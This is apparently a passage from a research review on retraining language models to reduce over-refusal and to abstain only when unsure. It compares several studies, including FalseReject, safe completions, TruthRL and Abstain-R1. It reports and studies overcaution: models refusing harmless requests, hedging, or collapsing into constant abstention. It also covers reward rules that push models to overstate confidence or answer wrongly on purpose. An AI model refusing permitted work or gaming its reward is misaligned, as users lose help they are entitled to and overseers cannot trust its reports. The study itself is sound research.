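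Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a training set of about 15,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, each with an example answer. One language model wrote the requests, another tried to judge whether they were really unsafe, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of a pool of models refused. They then fine-tuned models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from the new set. The figures show how often the replies were acceptable:

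| Model | Training examples | Harmless requests, FalseReject | Harmless requests, OR-Bench | Harmful requests, Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 65.5% | 53.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General and FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 57.4% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | General and FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% |

Replies to harmless requests improved greatly, and replies to harmful ones did not get worse. The gains were smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark from other researchers, than on test requests made in the same way as the training data. The models may have learned some features specific to requests made that way.

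The scoring makes the result look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer with safety warnings as acceptable for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that gave every request a cautious partial answer would score 100 per cent in every column. The example answers encourage similar behaviour. They distinguish safe from unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one, explain the possible dangers and end with advice to be careful. Training could have replaced refusals with disclaimers, giving users more information but also caveats that a harmless question may not need.

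The study also shows that training can easily fail to teach a model to refuse when it should. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned only on general reasoning examples, gave acceptable replies to 98 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench requests but only 33 per cent of the harmful Sorry-Bench ones. Adding about 1,300 FalseReject examples, this time with written reasoning, raised these figures to 100 and 98 per cent. A small set of examples that separate safe from unsafe uses can therefore increase a model's caution as well as reduce it.

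Zhang and colleagues started from base models so that existing safety training would not affect the results. Their percentages compare two ways of training a new model, so they don't measure how hard it is to change one that already refuses.

In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from models with safety training, such as Llama 2 7B Chat. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, as it read 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a refusal direction. They then fine-tuned one layer to shift activity further from refusal for harmless requests and further towards it for harmful ones.

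For a harmless request, the target is

current activity − α × component along the refusal direction

where α sets the size of the correction. If two harmless requests have components of 10 and 4 and α is 0.3, training tries to reduce them by 3 and 1.2. A request that strongly resembles a harmful one gets a bigger correction than one that barely does. When Dabas and colleagues tried the same shift for every request, the model stopped giving coherent replies.

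To check the proportional rule, they looked for the smallest shift that would turn each unwarranted refusal into an answer. The size of this shift correlated with the size of the component at 0.63, so the component accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the shift needed. The rule is a useful approximation, but it will still overcorrect some requests and undercorrect others.

This method avoids a problem with reinforcement learning, which can stall when unhedged replies are rare. The training signal comes from the activity that a request produces in the model, so the model does not need to generate replies during fine-tuning. Dabas and colleagues report less over-refusal on several benchmarks, while the models kept their ability to handle harmful requests. Because they changed existing chat models, their result is more direct evidence than Zhang and colleagues' result that retraining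 can reduce over-refusal.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce over-refusal if the reward does not favor refusing every request. A refusal is nearly always safe, so a reward for safety alone could teach a model to refuse everything. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, guarded against this by including harmless requests and scoring the replies for helpfulness. They started from a fine-tuned reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

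Kim and Kumar argue that previous reasoning models still refused too often because they tended to use their reasoning to justify a decision they had already made. To help their model tell ambiguous requests from harmful ones, they gave it two separate rewards on harmful requests, one for considering dangerous interpretations in its reasoning and one for giving a safe final answer. When they combined the two rewards into one score for the whole reply, answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training was more stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the reply. The resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested.

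### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's change to its safety training shows how a developer can reduce flat refusals without simply rewarding compliance. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend, so small changes in wording could reverse the result. For example, o3 gave full technical details when a user asked for the electrical specifications to ignite a firework compound, but refused when another prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms.

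The new training judges the reply instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is

helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks about igniting fireworks and might have either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. These invented scores show what the formula favours:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
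|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice and where to find professional guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

A full answer to a harmless question might score 0.9 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, so its overall score would be nine times that of the flat refusal. The formula penalises over-refusal but still gives the model an incentive to withhold dangerous details.

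To test the change, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe replies scored slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones.

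Most of that large gain on malicious requests must come from more informative ways of declining them, because a flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, while safety education scores 2 and concrete safe alternatives score 3. The gain therefore does not mean that the model stopped hedging where it should have answered. Over-refusal would show up on harmless requests, where the gain was small. Yuan and colleagues report safety and helpfulness scores, but not how often each version refused a harmless request.

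Human reviewers also preferred the new approach. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, they rated as safe 90 per cent of the safe-completion replies and 87 per cent of those from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the first large OpenAI model in the study to use safe completions. GPT-5 did better on both safety and helpfulness, and reviewers preferred it by a similar margin. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the new safety training. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 added a warranted hedge by withholding the specifications that o3 had supplied. Counting hedges would therefore have made the newer model look worse.

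Neither comparison follows the same weights before and after retraining. The controlled pair shows that a different reward produces a different balance of answers and refusals, but not how quickly a model trained to refuse would learn the new balance. The same limit applies to the broader trend Lambert describes, in which conspicuous refusals became less common as developers narrowed the range of harms they trained models to avoid.

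### Is it better to start again from a base model?

Lambert argues that developers set the balance between caution and helpfulness through their choice of training data, so the training method alone is not to blame for over-refusal. He discusses well-known cases from 2023, when Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. A system prompt can contribute to such refusals, as can a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the model. When either does, retraining the model may be the wrong remedy.

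Studies of safety training support the emphasis on data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on such requests paired with refusals, but models trained this way also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrases, which a model can learn to associate with refusal. For example, if "how do I" appears mainly before dangerous questions in the training data, the model could start refusing ordinary questions that begin the same way.

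*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests, and that existing remedies give little insight into why. This counts against the view that bad labels cause over-refusal, but it is consistent with the broader view that data choices do, because every dangerous request in a dataset can be labeled correctly while harmless requests with similar wording are missing.

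The learning process matters too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the refusal probability rose early in fine-tuning, even for ordinary requests. The proposed explanation is that an update on one request also affects others that the model represents similarly. Lambert lists hedging and over-refusal among the signs of over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well on an imperfect reward while its real quality declines. Better data can reduce both problems, but data alone does not cause either.

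In his advice about retraining, he makes the stronger claim that models with extensive post-training "can be much harder to change", and that a base model is often the best starting point for correcting over-refusal. If he is right, some of the habit persists when the training data improves. He does not cite an experiment that measures how much harder these models are to change.

Saturation could cause such a difficulty, as could a KL penalty that ties the policy to a model that refuses. Both can make behavior persist, but a short round of supervised training can reduce saturation, and using a different reference model can reduce the penalty's effect.

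Persistence aside, a base model can also be easier to work with because its developer can choose all the later training examples and inspect them for patterns that might cause over-refusal. Someone who starts from a released chat model may not know what data produced its habits, which makes the right correction harder to identify. But a developer who starts from a base model must rebuild the skills that post-training had already taught the chat model, so this approach is convenient mainly for those who already have the data and computing power.

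The available experiments do not show that existing training makes every change harder. Dabas and colleagues reduced over-refusal in chat models by adjusting one layer. When Song and colleagues trained models to abstain on unanswerable problems, the two instruction-tuned models often reached their final level within 50 steps, while the base version of Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. Previous post-training therefore sped up at least one change in behaviour, though this change increased hedging and may be weak evidence of how fast hedging would fall.

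Researchers could test Lambert's claim directly by giving the same corrective examples to a base model and to an over-refusing chat model built from it. They would then count the training steps each model needed to answer the same share of harmless requests while refusing the same share of harmful ones. If the chat model needed many more steps, the difference would measure how persistent its over-refusal is. If both needed about the same number, the case for starting again from the base model would depend on control over the data.

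## Can retraining make models hedge only when they are unsure?

Retraining can make a model's hedges match its errors much more closely, at least on questions like those in the training data. But most of the experiments start with models that answer too readily, so they are better evidence that training can add warranted hedges than that it can remove unwarranted ones.

### Scoring abstention separately

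The simplest correction to a reward for right answers alone gives abstention a score between those for right and wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used

reward = 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

This is the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of 1, so the confidence threshold is 50 per cent. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents. They compared this three-way reward with a two-way reward that also deducted a point for abstaining, and with supervised training. One supervised method, R-Tuning, replaces the answer with "I don't know" for questions the model failed in repeated attempts.

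| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 47% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% | 49% |
| Supervised, R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% | 41% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 40% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 26% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers than the one trained with the two-way reward, and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. On balance, about five in six of its extra abstentions replaced an error. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the two-way model answered nearly all of them wrongly.

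GRPO helps make abstentions selective because an abstention scores above the group average when the other replies are wrong and below it when they are right. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, abstention rose in groups with no right answer and fell in groups with at least one. These changes are direct evidence that one reward can reduce unwarranted abstention while increasing warranted abstention.

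The two approaches also generalized differently to school mathematics, which was not in the training data. The original model solved 83.0 per cent of the problems. After R-Tuning it solved 2.4 per cent and abstained on 91.3 per cent, so training on factual questions had made it abstain on mathematics problems it could solve. After training with the three-way reward it solved 84.6 per cent and abstained on 2.7 per cent.

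### How the score for abstaining changes the result

If an abstention scores r instead of 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried values of r from −0.5 to 0.5, which set this threshold between 25 and 75 per cent. As r increased, abstentions rose from 15 to 34 per cent, wrong answers fell from 27 to 16 per cent, and right answers fell from 58 to 51 per cent.

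Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much sharper change in one of their two models. They used medical multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells give the percentages of right, abstaining and wrong replies:

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
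| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The models' initial accuracy may explain why they behaved differently. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8 per cent of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it about −0.06 points per question. Qwen got 67.5 per cent right and would earn 0.35. Granite mostly answered when the score for abstaining was below −0.06 and mostly abstained when it was higher. Qwen answered most questions at every abstention score the researchers tried, all of which were below 0.35.

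Whether a model collapses into constant abstention also depends partly on this same comparison between answering everything and abstaining on everything. Developers can use it as a quick check before training, although the result can change if the model learns new facts or skills during training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few percentage points between rows may be due to chance.

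### When the model never tries abstaining

The three-way reward had no effect on abstention when Jha and colleagues applied it to open-ended mathematics. Granite said "I don't know" in 0.03 per cent of its replies, though the prompt told it to do so when uncertain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention. Training raised its accuracy from 46 to 66 per cent, but the trained model never abstained.

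Jha and colleagues then added a supervised training stage so that the model would start abstaining. In one version, they replaced a random 30 per cent of the example answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35 per cent of questions right, abstained on 39 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. They consider this a partial fix because the original model got 54 per cent wrong.

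The supervised stage looks less effective when judged by selective risk, the error rate on the questions a model chooses to answer. The model trained with it was wrong on 43 per cent of the questions it answered, while the model trained without it answered every question and was wrong on 34 per cent. The two runs scored abstaining differently, so the comparison is not exact, but the supervised stage seems to have made the model much less accurate.

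In another version, the model was trained to answer "I don't know" only to questions it had got wrong. Selective risk rose to 61 per cent, although this training should have taught the model to choose better when to abstain. After this supervised stage, about 60 per cent of its replies were abstentions, which Jha and colleagues think was too many for it to recover from. They suggest using a smaller share of abstentions in future.

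### Penalties for needless abstention

A developer who knows which training questions have answers can penalise abstention on those questions directly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this with mathematics problems, about 30 per cent of which lacked something needed to solve them. They began with supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then applied reinforcement learning. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward was as follows:

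| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −k | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | −k | 1 |

The penalty k determines how sure the model must be that a problem is unanswerable before abstaining pays. Suppose it gives a problem probability u of being unanswerable. It would solve the problem half the time if it were answerable, and could explain correctly what was missing if it were not. Abstaining then pays when

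u > (1 − u)(0.5 + k)

The table shows the resulting thresholds beside the results on a separate test:

| Training | Required u | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| k = 0 | 33% | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| k = 0.5 | 50% | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| k = 1 | 60% | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

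Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. With the penalty at k = 1, it abstained on about a fifth of them and answered 11 percentage points more of them correctly. The drawback was that it also abstained on fewer unanswerable questions. Raising k from 0.5 to 1 should have reduced those abstentions further, but they rose by 4 points, which may be ordinary variation between training runs.

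The penalty prevented new unwarranted abstentions but did not remove the old ones. The original model abstained on 18.8 per cent of answerable questions and the final model on 20.4 per cent. In another run, Liang and colleagues removed nearly all of these abstentions by leaving unanswerable problems out of the reinforcement learning. Abstention on answerable questions fell to 0.5 per cent and accuracy rose to 67.5 per cent, but the model had stopped hedging in general, abstaining on only 4.4 per cent of unanswerable questions.

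This reward also discourages hedging on every answerable problem. A wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, even if the problem is far beyond the model's ability. The model learns to look for defects in the question and to guess when it finds none. A developer who wants the model to admit gaps in its own knowledge also needs to penalize wrong answers.

Part of the improvement did not require retraining. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the original model's prompt, including one with an unanswerable question, it abstained on 59.2 per cent of unanswerable questions and 23.2 per cent of answerable ones. Reinforcement learning improved on this, but the original model already had most of the ability to spot an unanswerable question.

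### Rewards for honest confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question and state how confident it is. To discourage the model from exaggerating or understating its confidence, the developer can use a proper scoring rule, which makes the expected penalty lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

The Brier score is proper. If the chance of being right is p and the model states confidence c, the expected charge is

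p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, a square that is zero only when c = p. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 0.7, 0.25 when it states 0.9 and 0.30 when it states 1.

A penalty equal to the absolute difference between a model's stated confidence, c, and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is not proper, meaning that the model can sometimes lower its average penalty by misreporting its confidence. The penalty is 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, its average penalty is 0.42 when it reports 0.7 and 0.30 when it claims certainty, so training would push it to overstate its confidence.

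Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose, and the reward is one of the safe ones that Tan and colleagues describe.

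Under some proper scoring rules, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt. With the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If a right answer also adds one point, an honest attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success scores about −0.23 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a fixed bonus for right answers can always prevent this if the scoring rule has a limited range. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every question.

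They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, which would be 0 for a perfectly calibrated model:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error |
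|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions similar to the training questions, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other question sets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. The model could also assign high confidence to two contradictory answers. When the model trained only for right answers was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

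A model can be well calibrated and still hedge in the wrong places. If it is right 62 per cent of the time, it could state 62 per cent confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to withhold. The relevant measure is how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. This was 50 per cent, no better than chance, after training for right answers alone, and 69 per cent after training with the Brier score. On the other question sets it was 68 per cent. These confidence reports could support selective hedging, but many wrong answers would still receive higher confidence than right ones.

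Damani and colleagues started from a base model and used no KL penalty. Their result therefore shows how to teach a model with little previous training to express its confidence honestly, but not how readily a heavily post-trained model would change.

### Teaching hedges by example

Supervised training can teach a model to match its hedges to its uncertainty without an answer key. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 questions and checked how often each answer conflicted with the others. They converted the rate of agreement into a phrase from their scale, such as "possible" or "very likely". Another language model rewrote the answer to include the phrase, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

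This method can correct hedges that are too strong or too weak, because the strength of the hedges in the training examples depends on how consistently the model answers. Before this training, OLMo2 13B was asked to express uncertainty about who directed *Anything Else*. It named Woody Allen but said he might have shared the credit. After training, it dropped this unfounded doubt and called Allen "very likely", an estimate based on its own answers.

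The wording of the training examples affected the results. For Tülu 3 8B, the match between hedges and consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.71 when the hedge was part of the sentence, but only to 0.59 when it was a separate sentence such as "It is possible." Prompting the model to express uncertainty, without this training, also produced 0.59. The training changed OLMo2 13B's answers very little, with accuracy falling by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

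Eikema and colleagues keep the answer in their training examples and vary the hedging phrase, whereas R-Tuning removes the answer and teaches a single phrase that fits any question. If a model overuses "possible", the reader still has an answer to check, which they would not have if it overused "I don't know".

### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

Training the answering model may not be the most efficient way to choose which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared it with a separate selector, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. They scored replies by a threshold t:

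score = 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −t for a wrong answer

This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with every score multiplied by 1 − t. A system that always abstains scores zero, and any useful system should score higher.

The researchers tried four variants of reinforcement learning, which differed in the number of replies compared, the range of thresholds in the prompts and whether the reward followed the stated threshold. They ran each three times. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a modified copy on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict whether a proposed answer was right. The alternative that needed the least compute was a filter, for which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 other questions.

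These are the averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, on questions from the TriviaQA test:

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, four variants | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Original model with the filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original model with the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 |

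Each planned change improved the average score on TriviaQA, but the direction of the effect varied from run to run and every confidence interval included zero. Reinforcement learning still appears to have had an effect, since all four variants made far fewer errors than the untrained model. However, the comparison suggests that a developer would have done better with the selector, which improved on the filter in all three runs. Training three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

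The selector's rise in coverage came almost entirely from the stricter threshold, at which the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. At 0.65, both methods answered nearly the same share of questions, about 40 per cent, and selective risk fell from 23.0 per cent with the filter to 16.2 per cent with the selector. The results at 0.65 are a fairer comparison of how well each method chooses which questions to answer, because neither lowered its risk by answering fewer.

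On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector still made better choices than the filter on average. But 43.0 per cent of its answers were wrong, and it scored −0.012, below the zero it would have scored by always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector and its probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to NQ-Open without adjustment.

A selector also cannot release an answer the model never gives. The original model gave a usable answer to only 349 of the 500 NQ-Open questions, even though the prompt asked for its best short answer. If a model abstains too often, a developer would have to get it to answer more questions before a selector could evaluate those answers.

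### How often do frontier models abstain?

Wei and colleagues compared their method with o3 and GPT-5, two frontier models from 2025, on four sets of factual questions. These averages follow from the scores they report:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7% | 0.6% | 32.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 6.6% | 28.3% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 36% |
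| Llama 3.3 70B, three-way reward | 50.9% | 28.1% | 21.0% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than the retrained Llama model but was about as likely to be wrong when it answered. On the hardest set, which requires several steps of reasoning, it got 46 per cent right and 43 per cent wrong and abstained on about 11 per cent, so it hedged too little on these questions. The proportions may differ for newer frontier models, and a low abstention rate on factual questions does not show whether a model softens its answers or refuses too often elsewhere.

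### Why the results differ

The studies set different thresholds for models of different ability. The table compares each threshold with how often the model was right when it chose to answer, before training:

| Study and model | Threshold in training | Right when answering | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 53% | 8% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 25–65% | 71% | 7% |
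| Jha and colleagues, Granite 3.3 2B | 25–65% | 48% | 7% |
| Terven and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 60–90% | 57% | 21% |

Llama and Qwen3-4B started with accuracy above their thresholds, and both still answered most questions after training. Granite started below the two higher thresholds and mostly abstained when trained with them. Qwen3-14B started below every threshold, and reinforcement learning cut the share of questions it answered from 79 per cent to less than half. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but a threshold above a model's initial accuracy seems to make the model broadly cautious more easily than it teaches the model to choose well which questions to answer.

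A grader that rejects right answers because their wording differs from the answer key can raise the threshold for answering without the developer noticing. If it rejects a share m of right answers, a nominal threshold t becomes t/(1 − m). At a nominal 50 per cent, rejecting three right answers in ten raises the real threshold to 71 per cent, and rejecting half raises it to 100 per cent, so answering never scores better than abstaining. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got essentially none right.

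Terven and colleagues graded replies by exact matching throughout. They reviewed 150 replies by hand, including 62 that the grader had marked wrong, and judged 40 of those 62 to be right. They had not chosen the 150 replies to be representative, so the grader's overall error rate is unknown. Correcting these labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but could not undo any effect that exact matching had during training.

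The size of the training run also matters. Each reinforcement learning run by Terven and colleagues used 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled replies. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 20,000 questions, or about 640,000 in total. A small run may end before the model has learned which questions to answer, especially if few groups of replies contain both an answer and an abstention. When all eight replies in a group are answers, the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues subtracts the same penalty, t, from every score. Comparing each score with the group average then cancels the penalty, so its size has no effect.

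Some of the disagreement comes from what each paper compared. Wei and colleagues compared their reward mainly with prompting and other training methods. Terven and colleagues compared versions of a reward that already penalised errors, both with each other and with a calibrated filter. In their earlier experiments, a reward that penalised errors beat one that only rewarded right answers, on both datasets and for all three models.

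The two studies also found similar results on difficult new questions. On the hardest of Wei and colleagues' four test sets, their trained Llama 3.1 8B model abstained 69 per cent of the time but still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. It scored −0.9 on a scale where always abstaining scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

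## Do models adjust their hedging to stated stakes, or only learn a new default?

Models respond much more to being given the option to abstain than to being told how serious an error would be. Some large commercial models abstain more when the stated stakes rise, but they still answer too often. Small open models barely respond to the stakes, and attempts to train models to respond to them have had limited success.

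A model may therefore abstain more after retraining because it now weighs its chance of being right against the penalty for an error, or because it abstains more often whatever the penalty. Suppose retraining could produce two versions of the invented model that is right on 90 per cent of 60 easy questions and 20 per cent of 40 hard ones. One version follows the threshold stated in the prompt, and the other always answers the easy questions and abstains on the hard ones.

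| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error | Follows the threshold: abstentions | Score | Fixed default: abstentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0 | 57.8 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| 95% | 19 | 100 | 0 | 40 | −60 |

The two versions behave identically at 50 per cent, so a developer who trained and tested only at that threshold could not tell them apart. The fixed version's 40 abstentions are warranted at 50 per cent but not at 10. At 95 per cent it abstains too rarely and loses 19 points for each of its six wrong answers.

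### What large models do when the prompt states the stakes

In the journal version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They added the scoring rule to each question. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer nothing, and an abstention t points, where t is the confidence threshold. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a wrong answer when abstaining earns nothing.

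The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores at a penalty of 1, where always abstaining scores zero:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For the consistency check, each model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. The further gain from this check suggests that the models could have abstained more selectively than they did when given only the rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

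Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, barely responded to stated stakes. Their test, RiskEval, tells models the penalty for a wrong answer. The highest penalty is 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent confident. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, the models still answered almost everything. They did not noticeably change when told to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer.

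Overconfidence explains some of this. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89 per cent, and a penalty of 5 sets the threshold for answering at 83 per cent, so its stated confidence would often have justified answering. GPT-5 mini's behaviour is harder to explain, because its stated confidence averaged only 67 per cent. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence just 26 per cent of the time.

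Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, this raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5 nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. Even then, none of the ten models scored above zero on HLE. The threshold avoided many losses, but the models' stated confidence was still too high for them to gain by answering.

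### Offering abstention and raising the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of offering models the option to abstain from the effect of the threshold. In the main study, Moon tested three checkpoints, or saved versions, from each of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These were the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training and the released model. All 12 checkpoints answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

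At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows how often the models abstained:

| Model | Rule only, threshold 0.5 | Rule only, 0.9 | Rule and extra line, 0.5 | Rule and extra line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
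| Tülu 3 8B, released | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B, released | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B, released | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

Even without a scoring rule, the line raised average abstention from 4 to 54 per cent. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent. An instruction to say "I don't know" when the model did not know the answer, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55 per cent.

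When a model already abstains on 93 per cent of questions, a higher threshold can't increase abstention much. But Moon also tested four models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, that abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent of questions with the extra line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

### A test for inconsistent decisions

A model's abstention rate can stay flat even if the model follows the threshold, because its confidence in nearly all its answers might be below even the lowest threshold. Moon therefore used a test that does not require knowing the model's confidence. If a model gives itself a 70 per cent chance of naming a film's director correctly, it should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. Whatever its confidence, it should never abstain at 0.5 and then answer the same question at 0.9.

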